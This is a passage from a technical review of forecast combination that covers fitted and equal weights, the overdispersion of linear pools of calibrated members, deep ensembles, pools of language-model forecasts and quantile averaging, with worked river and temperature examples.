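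The usual explanation is estimation error. With two members, an estimated weight ŵ makes the pool's expected score worse than the best possible by d(ŵ − w₁)², where w₁ is the best weight. Equal weights make it worse by d(1/2 − w₁)². Estimating the weight therefore gives a better expected score than equal weights only if the typical error of the estimate is smaller than the distance between 1/2 and the best weight.

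In the river example, that distance was 0.053. Suppose the difference between the two models' daily CRPS has a mean of 0.2 m and a standard deviation of 2 m. The standard error of the estimated weight after T independent days is then

2/(2 × 1.889 × √T) = 0.53/√T,

which is below 0.053 only if the town has more than 100 days of data. For a quarterly economic survey, 100 observations take 25 years, by which time the members' ranking may have changed. More members make the problem harder, because there are more weights to estimate.

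Krüger's simulations show the same trade-off. The outcome is the sum of three signals and noise. Each of three forecasters sees one signal and issues the correct distribution given that signal. The simulations vary how much better the third forecaster is than the other two. The table gives the average CRPS in each case.

| Third forecaster's advantage | Equal weights | Weights fitted to 16 outcomes | Weights fitted to 125 outcomes |
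|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| About 12% | 0.98–0.99 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| About 30% | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

Krüger concludes that estimated weights outperform equal weights even with few observations, but with 16 observations they did so only when the third forecaster was much better.

All fixed weights left much room for improvement. Ideal weights that responded to each day's forecasts would have scored between 0.80 and 0.84, even when the forecasters were exchangeable. Krüger's practical version of these weights, which predicts each member's score from the forecasts, did about as well as fixed weights.

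### Results for density forecasts

Studies of density forecasts have found anything from a small loss to a substantial gain from fitting weights to past scores instead of using equal weights. The next table compares the two methods. The first four rows come from Krüger and the last two from Wang, Kang and colleagues. Lower values are better, but the rows use different scores and units.

| Forecast | Record used for fitting | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Best member |
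|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, current quarter | 16 quarters | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| US inflation, one year ahead | 16 quarters | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.67 |
| Canadian dollar | 125 days | 0.1824 | 0.1807 | 0.1811 |
| Japanese yen | 125 days | 0.3456 | 0.3457 | 0.3446 |
| Walmart sales | 56 days | 1.186 | 1.161 | 1.129 |
| Air force spare parts | 6 months | 1.685 | 1.536 | 1.762 |

For inflation, fitted weights were 8% better than equal weights at one horizon and 4% worse at the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The exchange-rate forecasts combined ten versions of one simple method, which used between one and ten years of past data. With such similar members, the weights made little difference. The gain for the Canadian dollar was significant but only 1%, and equal weights tended to do better under squared error.

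The last two rows are from Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026), who combined four methods of forecasting demand for 28,903 series of Walmart product sales and 5,000 series of Royal Air Force spare parts. They scored the forecasts with the version of the CRPS for whole numbers. Fitted weights improved on equal weights by 2% for Walmart, where one of the four methods beat both pools. For spare parts the improvement was 9%, which is surprising given that the fitting period was only six months. Each comparison uses a single test period, 28 days for Walmart and six months for spare parts, so the gains might differ in other periods.

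A better score didn't always lead to better decisions. Wang, Kang and colleagues also calculated the cost of stocking the spare parts according to each forecast, assuming that a missing part costs four times as much as an unused one. The cost was 36.2 with fitted weights and 35.5 with equal weights.

The Swiss wind forecasts are stronger evidence for fitted weights. Allen and colleagues estimated just three weights at each of 82 weather stations from two years of daily forecasts, and tested them on a third year. The fitted pool's CRPS was 10 to 16% lower than that of the best model. The equally weighted pool did better than the best model at some forecast horizons and worse at others. These results are consistent with the estimation-error explanation, since the record was long and the models differed a lot in accuracy.

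Allen and colleagues also estimated a separate weight for every run, which improved the CRPS by another 3 to 6%. The control runs were typically the best point forecasts but got the least weight. They suggest that the variation among the perturbed runs is more useful for building a distribution. A member's weight thus depends on what it adds to the others, so a member that is accurate on its own can still get little weight.

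Bjørnland and colleagues combined up to 144 models of Norwegian GDP and 84 of inflation. Weights based on log scores generally outperformed the other weights they tried, while selecting a single model generally gave poor density forecasts. They note that Jore and colleagues, also in 2010, found that performance-based weights improved on simple ones for densities. The puzzle therefore seems weaker for densities than for point forecasts, although far fewer studies have examined densities.

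### Pulling the weights toward a safe choice

One way to limit estimation error is regularization, which penalizes weights for moving too far from a chosen starting point. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, apply it to point forecasts. In the simplest version, the weights minimize

Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ)²,

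where xᵢ is member i's current forecast, x̄ is the simple average and hᵢ is a weight based on past accuracy. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from today's average, which would help with a unit error like the one above. The second keeps the weights close to what the record suggests. Su and colleagues choose λ, which sets the balance, by testing different values on recent data. Their final forecast averages six versions of the method.

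They first tested it on forecasts of Walmart sales from the M5 competition. They estimated weights for between 5 and 50 of the top teams from three weeks of forecasts and tested them on the fourth. The error was 2.3 to 6.2% lower than that of the simple average. Their best method based only on past accuracy ranged from 0.8% worse than the simple average with 5 teams to 4.2% better with 50. Weights from ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients but lets them be negative and doesn't make them sum to 1, did much worse. With 20 teams and 21 days of data, their error was more than six times that of the simple average.

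The second test used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. Su and colleagues improved on the simple average by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for changes in unemployment and 2.5% for consumer price inflation. The three methods that used only past accuracy did worse than the simple average in eight of nine comparisons. Su and colleagues suggest that past performance is less informative in this survey because its membership keeps changing.

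These results support using past accuracy cautiously, but they come from averaging point forecasts. A forecast far from today's average might improve a density pool by widening it, but this method would give that forecast less weight.

### Panels whose membership changes

Equal weights also cause problems when the set of members changes. If the model that predicts a high river fails to run one day, the average includes only the low model, and the forecast chance of a flood drops from 25% to 0.1% only because a model is missing.

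*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters. More than 130 forecasters have taken part since the survey began, many only occasionally. Johnson and colleagues selected 16 who had submitted many forecasts of inflation one year ahead. They used the first 42 quarters to start their method and the next 57 to test it.

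Their method, Bayesian predictive synthesis, treats each forecaster's density as uncertain information about a signal and predicts inflation from a constant plus a weighted sum of the signals. This is not a linear pool. The coefficients can change over time and don't have to sum to 1. When a forecaster is absent, the method infers the missing signal from the forecasters who responded, using the assumed correlations between forecasters, and increases the uncertainty accordingly.

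| Method | Root-mean-square error relative to equal weights | Total log score relative to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive synthesis | 7 to 8% lower | 32 to 33 lower |
| Weights inversely proportional to past squared error | 13% higher | 0.9 higher |
| Equal weights, with each absent forecaster's last forecast reused | 3% higher | 8.5 higher |

The improvement in log score is large, nearly 0.6 per quarter, but most of it came during the COVID-19 pandemic and the inflation surge that followed. In the middle of the test period, the method did worse than equal weights. The method's constant and estimated noise can also correct errors that all the forecasters share, which reweighting them can't do. The study is therefore good evidence for modeling a changing panel, but not for unequal weights in a linear pool. The one set of performance-based weights it tested did worse than equal weights.

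### Learned pools of language-model forecasts

Language models can supply many forecasts of the same question, but their developers differ enough that the models are probably not equally accurate. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) investigate whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. The models forecast probabilities of yes-or-no events, not densities, and the researchers score each forecast by its squared difference from the outcome.

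Peng and colleagues used 70 models from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasts of real events, and arranged them in 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. Within each group, they combined every pair of models weaker than the best one, which gave 1,121 pairs in all. They estimated the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

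| Result on the test questions | Learned weights | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Pair matched or beat the group's best model | 28.1% | 6.2% |
| Pair did at least as well as both of its members | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Groups with at least one pair that matched or beat the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

This is a favorable setting for learned weights because each pair has only two weights to estimate and at least about 500 questions to estimate them from. The number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

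The learned weights must be non-negative, but they don't have to sum to 1. If they sum to 0.8, two models that both give an event a 90% chance produce a combined forecast of 72%. Some of the advantage over the simple average may therefore come from correcting model probabilities that are generally too high or too low. Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting individual models in this way could explain their results, and found that it generally could not.

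The choice of the best model also used the test questions, so it could not have been made in advance. This makes the comparison harder for the pairs, since the chosen model may have done well partly by chance. The 11 of 16 is weaker evidence than the 28.1%, because it counts every group in which at least one pair succeeds, and with many pairs, one may succeed by chance. Some of the questions are also parts of a larger one, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or in only the first. The random split could put one part in the training half and another in the test half, which may make the learned weights look somewhat better than they would on new events.

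## Why calibrated members can give a badly calibrated average

A pool of calibrated members can be miscalibrated even with good weights. Disagreement between the members widens the pool but also makes its mean more accurate, so the pool is too wide for the errors in its mean.

### The average of the members' PITs

Gneiting and Ranjan credit Hora with proving, in 2004, that a linear pool of two different calibrated densities is never calibrated. They extend the result to any number of members and show which way the pool goes wrong. Their theorem concerns the variance of the PIT, which is 1/12 for a calibrated forecast and smaller for one that is too wide. It assumes that every weight is positive and that any two members differ at least some of the time. Then:

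- the pool's PIT variance is never larger than the largest PIT variance among the members;
- it is strictly smaller if each member's PIT can fall anywhere between 0 and 1;
- if every member's PIT variance is also exactly 1/12, the pool's is below 1/12, so the pool is overdispersed.

The proof is short.

1. The pool's cumulative distribution is the weighted average of the members' cumulative distributions at every value, including the outcome. The pool's PIT is therefore the weighted average of the members' PITs, Z = w₁Z₁ + … + wₙZₙ.
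2. The variance of Z is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ). No covariance can exceed the largest of the members' variances, and the products wᵢwⱼ sum to 1, so the variance of Z can't exceed it either.
3. The two are equal only if all the PITs are perfectly correlated, so that Z₁ = a + bZ₂ with b > 0, and likewise for every other pair. If both PITs range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, then a = 0 and b = 1. The two members would always have the same PIT, which the assumption that they differ rules out.

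For n calibrated members with equal weights, if every pair of PITs has correlation r, the pool's PIT variance is

(1/12) × [r + (1 − r)/n].

If the members' probability integral transform (PIT) values have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average's PIT is 0.063 for two members and 0.046 for ten, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. Adding calibrated members therefore makes the average's calibration worse.

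### Two forecasters with one gauge each

Suppose that a river's level tomorrow, in meters above its seasonal norm, is

Y = X₁ + X₂ + e,

where X₁ is the contribution of rain in one valley, X₂ is the contribution of rain in another, and e is unpredictable. All three are independent standard normal variables. Each of two forecasters has a gauge in one valley, so forecaster i knows only Xᵢ. The other two terms have a combined variance of 2, and the forecaster correctly issues N(Xᵢ, 2). Knüppel and Krüger use a more general version of this example, in which the two signals may be correlated.

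The simple average has mean (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its variance is 2 plus the disagreement, (X₁ − X₂)²/4, which averages 0.5, so the expected variance of the pool is 2.5. But the error of its mean is

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (X₁ + X₂)/2 + e,

which has a variance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The pool's variance is thus too large by 1, on average. Its PIT variance is 0.062, and its central 90% intervals contain about 96% of the outcomes.

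Someone who saw both gauges would issue N(X₁ + X₂, 1).

| Forecast | Average variance | Squared error of the mean | Average CRPS (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Simple average | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Both gauges | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

The pool is the only one of these forecasts that isn't calibrated, but it has a better CRPS than either forecaster. Pooling is therefore still worthwhile here, although a better combination is possible.

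The pool can also be centred in the wrong place. If both gauges read 2, both forecasters issue N(2, 2), so the pool is also N(2, 2) and gives a 24% chance of a level above 3 m. The correct forecast, N(4, 1), gives 84%. Each forecaster assumes that rain in the other valley is average, and averaging the forecasts doesn't correct that assumption, even though the two forecasts together show it to be false.

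The pool also widens when the forecasters disagree, even though its mean is no less accurate on those days. Its variance is 2 when they agree and 3 when they differ by 2 m, but the expected squared error of its mean is 1.5 in both cases, because the error depends on X₁ + X₂, which is independent of X₁ − X₂. Knüppel and Krüger prove more generally that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the combined mean if the forecasts and the outcome are jointly normal, the forecasts are unbiased and the weights minimize that error.

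With other weights, disagreement can be informative. If one forecaster is much more accurate than the other, a large disagreement suggests that equal weights have pulled the average far from the better forecast. Disagreement can also rise and fall with the variability of the outcome, which may be why it helped predict the errors in forecasts of French electricity consumption.

### Twice the disagreement

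As before, disagreement raises a linear pool's variance above its members' average variance and lowers the squared error of its mean below their average squared error, by the same amount each time. With fixed weights, taking expected values therefore gives

pool's excess variance = members' average excess variance + 2 × expected disagreement,

where excess variance is the forecast variance minus the squared error of the mean. If the members' variances are right on average, the first term on the right is zero and the pool's variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. In the example, that is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Knüppel and Krüger proved this result for variances.

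Krüger extends this to every kernel score, including the CRPS. A density forecast's implied score is the average score it would get if outcomes followed that density. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if, on average, its actual score matches its implied score, and underconfident if its actual score is better (lower). Pooling raises the implied score by the disagreement and lowers the actual score by the same amount, so a pool of realistic members is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement. In the example, the pool's implied CRPS is 0.89 m and its actual CRPS is 0.71 m. The gap of 0.18 m is twice the expected disagreement of 0.09 m.

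Adding forecasters doesn't close the gap between the pool's expected variance and its squared error. In Krüger's example with three independent signals and one forecaster for each, the expected variance is 25/6, or about 4.2, and the squared error is 17/6, or about 2.8, so the gap grows from 1 to 4/3.

Choosing better weights doesn't remove the excess variance either. If the members are equally accurate, the weights that minimize the squared error of the pool's mean also maximize disagreement, and therefore the pool's excess variance. The best weights for the mean can therefore differ from the best weights for the whole density. Knüppel and Krüger simulate the two-gauge example with a variance of 1.5 for the second signal, which makes the second forecaster more accurate. The best weight on the first forecaster is 40% for the mean but only 30% for the pool's log score, because weighting one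 forecaster more heavily reduces the excess variance.

### How this fits with the law of total probability

This theorem and the exact derivation of the linear pool from the law of total probability rest on different assumptions about the members, so the contradiction between them is only apparent.

Suppose that a fair coin decides whether each day's river level follows the low model's density, N(7, 1), or the high model's, N(10, 1). The simple average of the two densities is then exactly right, and its variance and the average squared error of its mean are both 3.25. The low model is right on half of the days and 3 m too low on the others, so its squared error averages 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, although its variance is only 1. The high model has the same error and variance, so both models are badly overconfident over the whole record.

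The formula for excess variance shows that the pool has no excess only if the members' variances are too small by twice the disagreement. Here the disagreement is 2.25 and the shortfall is 4.5.

Draws from a posterior distribution behave the same way. In the earlier temperature example, the unknown mean θ had a posterior variance of 1 and the temperature varied around it with a variance of 1. A single draw θᵢ gives the forecast N(θᵢ, 1). The squared error of this forecast's mean averages 3, because the temperature's variation around θ, the uncertainty about θ and the randomness of the draw each contribute 1.

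| Situation | Members' variance | Members' squared error | Disagreement | Pool's variance | Pool's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters, one gauge each | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| One river model is right, by coin toss | 1 | 5.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Many posterior draws | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the first row, the derivation fails at its third step, which requires each member's density to be correct given everything the user knows, including the other forecasts. The density N(X₁, 2) is correct for someone who knows only X₁. A user who sees both forecasts can read X₁ and X₂ off their means, and for that user the correct density is N(X₁ + X₂, 1). Both forecasters are correct given what they saw, so there is no hidden fact about which one is "right".

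This also explains why forecasts of 7 m and 10 m could justify a flood probability of either 25% or 1.7%. The 1.7% figure was correct when each model was calibrated on its own.

So calibrating the members before averaging them isn't always an improvement. Widening each posterior draw until its variance matched its squared error of 3 would give the pool a variance of 4, twice the correct value.

### No division of information makes the linear pool right

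One might hope that the gauge example is unlucky, and that the linear pool would be correct if the forecasters' information overlapped in some other way. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that it never is. They call a combination formula coherent if there is at least one joint distribution of forecasts and outcome in which:

- every member issues the correct distribution given its own information;
- any two members differ at least some of the time;
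- the formula gives the correct distribution given all the forecasts.

A linear pool with positive weights is never coherent. If it were, the first condition would make every member calibrated, because a forecast that is correct given some body of information always has uniform PITs. The previous theorem would then make the pool overdispersed. But the third condition would make the pool calibrated, and a calibrated forecast cannot be overdispersed.

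Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found the same problem in 1995 for yes-or-no events, where it is easier to see. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Two forecasters each see a clue that is right 80% of the time, and their clues err independently. Each forecaster puts the chance of rain at 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the linear pool is also 80%. But both clues point to rain on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of rainy days and only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of dry days, so the correct probability is 64/68, or about 94%. No choice of weights can give 94%, because a weighted average can't exceed the larger forecast.

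The theorem is a strong reason not to treat the linear pool as a summary of the members' evidence. Gneiting and Ranjan acknowledge that the theorem matters less for practical forecasting, because real forecasts are hardly ever correct even given the information they are based on.

### Overconfident members

If the members are overconfident, their disagreement widens the pool and offsets some of their overconfidence. Suppose each forecaster with a gauge ignores rain in the other valley and issues N(Xᵢ, 1) instead of N(Xᵢ, 2). Each member's variance is then 1, but its expected squared error is still 2. Disagreement adds 0.5 to the pool's expected variance, making it 1.5, which equals the expected squared error of the pool's mean. The pool's PIT variance is 0.085, close to the ideal 0.083, while each member's is 0.116.

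Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools succeed in practice, since members are often underdispersed. The first part of their theorem also guarantees that the pool's PIT variance doesn't exceed that of its most overconfident member.

However, the match in this example is a coincidence, because it requires the members' variances to be too small by exactly twice the disagreement, and real forecasters have no reason to err by that amount. The pool's variance is also right only on average. On days when the two gauges agree, the pool's variance is 1, but the expected squared error is still 1.5.

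Pooling can't help when all the members are too wide. If the outcome is N(0, 1) and the members issue N(0, 2) and N(0, 3), the pool is too wide whatever the weights. A user who suspects the members are underconfident therefore needs another way to correct the width.

### Errors that all the members share

Disagreement between members reflects only the errors that differ between them. Suppose ten river models all take their rainfall from the same weather forecast. An error in that forecast shifts all ten predictions together, and this shared error has a variance of 2. Each model also has an independent error with a variance of 0.2, and each issues a normal density with a variance of 0.5.

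- Each model's squared error averages 2 + 0.2 = 2.2, so the models are badly overconfident.
- Averaging cancels most of the models' own errors but none of the shared error. The squared error of the pool's mean is 2 + 0.2/10 = 2.02.
- The expected disagreement is 0.2 × (1 − 1/10) = 0.18, so the pool's variance is about 0.68.

The pool's variance is only a third of what it should be, and its 90% intervals would contain about 66% of the outcomes. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help. With a thousand, the variance would be 0.70 and the squared error 2.00.

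The user can't detect this from the forecasts. If the rainfall forecast were perfect, the ten models' forecasts would differ just as much and the pool's variance would still be 0.68, but the squared error of its mean would be only 0.02. The same set of densities can therefore give a pool that is far too narrow or far too wide, and the user can tell which only from a record of past outcomes.

Shared errors do much less harm if each model's variance includes them. If all ten models issued a variance of 2.2, they would be calibrated and the pool's variance would be 2.38, while the squared error would be 2.02. The pool's variance would then be 18% too large, compared with 67% in the gauge example. In general, pooling calibrated members does little damage when their disagreement is small relative to their variance.

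### Evidence from temperatures, share prices and inflation

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the theorem on simulated data, on two-day-ahead forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, and on daily returns of the S&P 500. They fitted the weights to past log scores. In the simulation, three forecasters shared one signal and each had a private one, and each forecast was correct given its forecaster's two signals.

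| Data | Members' PIT variance | Pool's PIT variance | Best member's log score | Pool's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.081–0.086 | 0.066 | 1.992 | 1.922 |
| Seattle temperature | 0.067–0.074 | 0.057 | 2.041 | 2.010 |
| S&P 500 returns | 0.078, 0.081 | 0.079 | −3.458 | −3.469 |

The pool was clearly too wide in the first two cases but still had a better log score than any member. For the S&P 500, where 82% of the weight went to one of the two members, pooling hardly changed the PIT variance.

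The Seattle members were eight weather model runs. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted a normal density to 500 days of each run's past errors. These densities were somewhat too wide in the 559-day test period, and pooling them increased the excess width. Their standard deviations ranged from 1.96 to 2.21 °C. When Gneiting and Ranjan instead used the method of Raftery and colleagues, the standard deviation shared by all the members was only 1.57 °C. This is good evidence that the components of a well-calibrated pool need to be narrower than forecasts meant to be used alone.

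Knüppel and Krüger studied forecasts of US inflation from 1976 to 2018. One of their two members put a distribution, estimated from past errors, around the average point forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The other was a purely statistical model. Both had variances larger than their squared errors, so adding the disagreement between them could only increase the excess.

One study compared the simple average with a version that had the disagreement between forecasts removed. Their log scores didn't differ significantly one or two quarters ahead. Three to five quarters ahead, the version without disagreement was significantly better, but only by about 0.013, so disagreement did only a little harm. The study doesn't show whether the survey's own published average is too wide, because that average combines the respondents' individual densities, which may be overconfident.

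The case studies in Krüger's 2026 paper apply a newer test that compares each pool's implied score with its actual score. The pool of a survey-based forecast and a statistical model of US inflation showed no significant miscalibration at either horizon. For the current quarter, the difference between the two scores was almost zero relative to its standard error.

The pool's realistic forecast for the current quarter is consistent with the theory. Its energy score was about 0.095 better than its members' average, so pooling must have shifted the forecast toward underconfidence by twice that, or about 0.19. The members must therefore have been overconfident by about 0.19 on average, which canceled the shift.

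Krüger found significant underconfidence in exchange rate forecasts for the Canadian dollar and the British pound, but not for the euro or the yen. Pooling is probably not the main reason. For the Canadian dollar, the equally weighted pool's CRPS was only 0.0018 better than its worst member's, so pooling can account for a gap of at most twice that, or 2% of the score. If the gap was larger, the members themselves were too wide, perhaps because some were based on longer records that included more volatile periods.

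### Neural-network ensembles

Image classification networks assign a probability to each class, and an ensemble usually averages these probabilities, which makes it a linear pool. Researchers had reported conflicting results on whether this improves calibration. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why calibrated networks don't generally produce a calibrated ensemble.

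Their argument is about confidence, the probability a forecast gives to its most likely class. If one network gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", and another gives the reverse, both have a confidence of 60%, but their average has a confidence of only 50%. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, because no member gives the ensemble's most likely class more probability than it gives its own.

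If the members are calibrated on a group of images, their average confidence equals their average accuracy on those images. The ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence, so if the ensemble were calibrated on these images too, its accuracy couldn't exceed the members' average accuracy. If averaging does make the predictions more accurate, the ensemble must therefore be underconfident. Wu and Gales also observed this loss of calibration in experiments on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

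Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, reach the same conclusion through squared error. For yes-or-no forecasts, they measure overconfidence as the actual squared error minus the squared error that the forecast probabilities imply. They show that averaging lowers this measure by the weighted average squared difference between pairs of members, which is again twice the disagreement. In the rain example with two clues, the pool's probabilities imply a squared error of 0.189, but its actual squared error is 0.131.

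Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks on each of three image collections, using only 1,000 to 5,000 training images. The averaged predictions were consistently less confident than those of the individual networks. Lower confidence helps when the networks are overconfident, as they often are, so averaging itself can seem to produce calibration.

The effect is harmful when the members are already underconfident. Mixup, a popular training method, blends pairs of images and their labels. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained this way are typically underconfident. They trained networks with mixup on full-sized datasets and formed ensembles of 20 in two other ways. SWAG draws sets of weights from around a trained solution, and MC-dropout switches off random parts of one network each time it makes a prediction. The next table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage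 points. CIFAR-10 is a similar collection with 10 classes.

| Images | Method | Single networks | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SWAG | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MC-dropout | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | SWAG | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | MC-dropout | 4.9 | 9.1 |

The ensemble was less well calibrated in all four cases, and for MC-dropout on CIFAR-100 the gap nearly doubled. These results concern image classes rather than densities, but they fit the theory well because averaging lowered confidence whether or not the members were overconfident.

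Rahaman and Thiery tested networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that predictions became more overconfident for images less like the training data. An ensemble that looks calibrated overall may therefore be underconfident on familiar images and overconfident on unfamiliar ones.

Both studies conclude that the ensemble's forecast needs calibrating, rather than each member's. Rahaman and Thiery average the forecasts first and then correct the result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites Wu and Gales's finding and considers applying a single shared correction to all the networks before averaging. Choosing that correction by the performance of the whole ensemble accounts for the confidence that averaging will remove, which calibrating each network separately can't do.

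## Averaging quantiles instead of densities

Quantile averaging combines forecasts by averaging the members' values at each probability level. If Qᵢ(p) is member i's p-quantile, the combined forecast has the quantiles

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p),

with non-negative weights that sum to 1. On a graph of the members' cumulative distributions, the linear pool picks a river level and averages the heights of the curves there. Quantile averaging picks a height and averages the river levels at which the curves reach it. Forecasters therefore call the pool vertical averaging and quantile averaging horizontal averaging. Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, trace the method to the biologist Vincent, who used it in the early 1900s, and some authors still call it Vincentization.

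The 84% quantiles of the two river models, N(7, 1) and N(10, 1), are 8 m and 11 m, so their average is 9.5 m. Every other quantile of the high model is also 3 m above the low model's, so averaging them all gives N(8.5, 1). Under this combined forecast, the chance of passing 10 m is 7%, compared with 25% under the linear pool.

The logarithmic pool also gives N(8.5, 1) here, but only because the two models have the same standard deviation. For the airport temperatures, with means of 18 and 22 °C and standard deviations of 1 and 2 °C, quantile averaging gives a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, while the logarithmic pool gives 18.8 °C and 1.3 °C.

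### Mean, shape and width

The mean of a distribution is the integral of its quantiles over all probability levels, so averaging the quantiles averages the means and gives the same mean as the linear pool. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) showed that the quantile average never has a larger variance than the linear pool.

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and look up every member's u-quantile. Each Qᵢ(u) then follows member i's distribution, and their weighted average follows the quantile average.
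2. The variance of that weighted average is Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(Qᵢ(u), Qⱼ(u)). A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the variance is at most (Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ)².
3. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so this is at most Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ², the members' average variance. The pool's variance is the same average plus the members' disagreement.

For the airport temperatures, the quantile average has a variance of 2.25, the members' average variance is 2.5, and the pool's variance is 6.5.

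Quantile averaging also preserves the shape of the members' distributions if they all belong to one location-scale family, such as the normal or logistic family. Distributions in such a family differ only in center and width, so member i has quantiles μᵢ + σᵢL(p), where L(p) is the quantile function of the family's standard distribution. Averaging these gives μ + σL(p), where μ is the average center and σ the average width. Fakoor and colleagues consider preserving the shape an advantage if the shape is right and a problem if it is only a working assumption.

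Averaging quantiles makes extreme values much less likely than the pool does. The slope of a quantile function is one over the density, so at each probability level the density of the quantile average is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' densities at their own quantiles, which is close to the smallest of them. In the airport example, model B gives a 2.3% chance of passing 26 °C, the pool gives 1.1%, and the quantile average gives 0.003%.

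Quantile averaging also depends on the scale of measurement. If two models' median forecasts of deaths are 100 and 10,000, their average is 5,050, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 1,000. The pool is the same on either scale. Quantile averaging also requires a single numerical outcome, so unlike the pool, it can't directly combine forecasts of unordered categories or joint forecasts of temperature and wind.

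### Noise around one forecast or rival scenarios

The width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the members are. If the high river model had predicted 20 m instead of 10 m, the quantile average would have been N(13.5, 1), which makes a flood virtually certain even though the low model gives it a probability of 0.1%. The linear pool would have given a probability of 50%.

Averaging quantiles makes sense only if the differences between members are noise. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2024), in *hubEnsembles*, describe the method as treating the members' distributions as uncertain estimates of one true distribution, so their differences are sampling error and should cancel. The linear pool instead treats the distributions as alternative futures, each with some probability of being the true one.

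Suppose the correct forecast is N(m, 1), and each of ten neural networks issues N(m + eᵢ, 1), where the eᵢ are independent training errors with variance 0.5. The quantile average has variance 1, and its mean has an expected squared error of 1.05 as a prediction of the outcome, so its width is nearly right. The pool has an expected variance of 1.45, because its variance includes the spread of the training errors as well as the uncertainty about the outcome.

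But if the members are draws from a posterior distribution, quantile averaging is overconfident. In the earlier temperature example, with many draws, the quantile average has a variance of 1 but a squared error of 2. The linear pool has a variance of 2, which matches its squared error. The draws differ because the true mean is unknown, and quantile averaging discards that uncertainty.

We can express the choice between the quantile average and the pool in terms of the members' calibration. Suppose all members have the same shape and width, and let D be the expected disagreement between their means. The squared error of the combined mean is the members' average squared error minus D. The quantile average has the same variance as each member, while the pool has that variance plus D.

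| Members' variance | Quantile average | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Too wide by D | Too wide by 2D |
| Too small by D | Correct | Too wide by D |
| Too small by 2D | Too narrow by D | Correct |

The ten networks are close to the second row, and the posterior draws are in the third. Only a record of past outcomes can show which row applies to a real ensemble.

### Calibrated members

Quantile averaging reduces the pool's excess width when the members are calibrated, but doesn't eliminate it. In the example of two forecasters with one rain gauge each, both forecasts have a variance of 2, so their quantile average does too. The squared error of its mean is 1.5, so its excess variance is 0.5, half the pool's. Its PIT variance is 0.070, compared with 0.062 for the pool and 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. Its expected CRPS is 0.69 m, slightly better than the pool's 0.71 m but much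 worse than the 0.56 m of a forecast that uses both gauges properly. Like the pool, it is centered too low when both gauges read high.

Krüger proves a general version of this result for the CRPS. If the members' actual scores match their implied scores on average, the quantile average is underconfident, but its expected implied score is no larger than the pool's. The proof requires a positive probability that the outcome falls between the members' quantiles, a condition that fails only in unusual cases.

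Writing the CRPS in terms of quantiles, as Fakoor and colleagues do, makes the reason easier to see. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss averaged over all probability levels. At level p, the quantile loss is the distance between the outcome and the forecast quantile, multiplied by p if the outcome is above the quantile and by 1 − p if it is below. This loss is a convex function of the forecast quantile, so averaging the quantiles never makes the CRPS worse than the members' average score, and improves it when the outcome falls between their quantiles. But the implied CRPS is a linear function of the quantiles, so averaging leaves it at the members' average. If the members' actual and implied scores matched before averaging, the actual score is better than the implied one afterward.

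This gain depends on the outcome, unlike the pool's gain. If the river peaks at 8.5 m, midway between the two models' forecasts, the quantile average has a CRPS of 0.234 m and the pool 0.522 m. If it peaks at 7 m, the quantile average has a CRPS of 0.994 m and the pool 0.863 m.

Krüger also shows that the quantile average has the smaller implied score under squared error, the CRPS, and any other proper score for which the pool's score is a convex function of the outcome.

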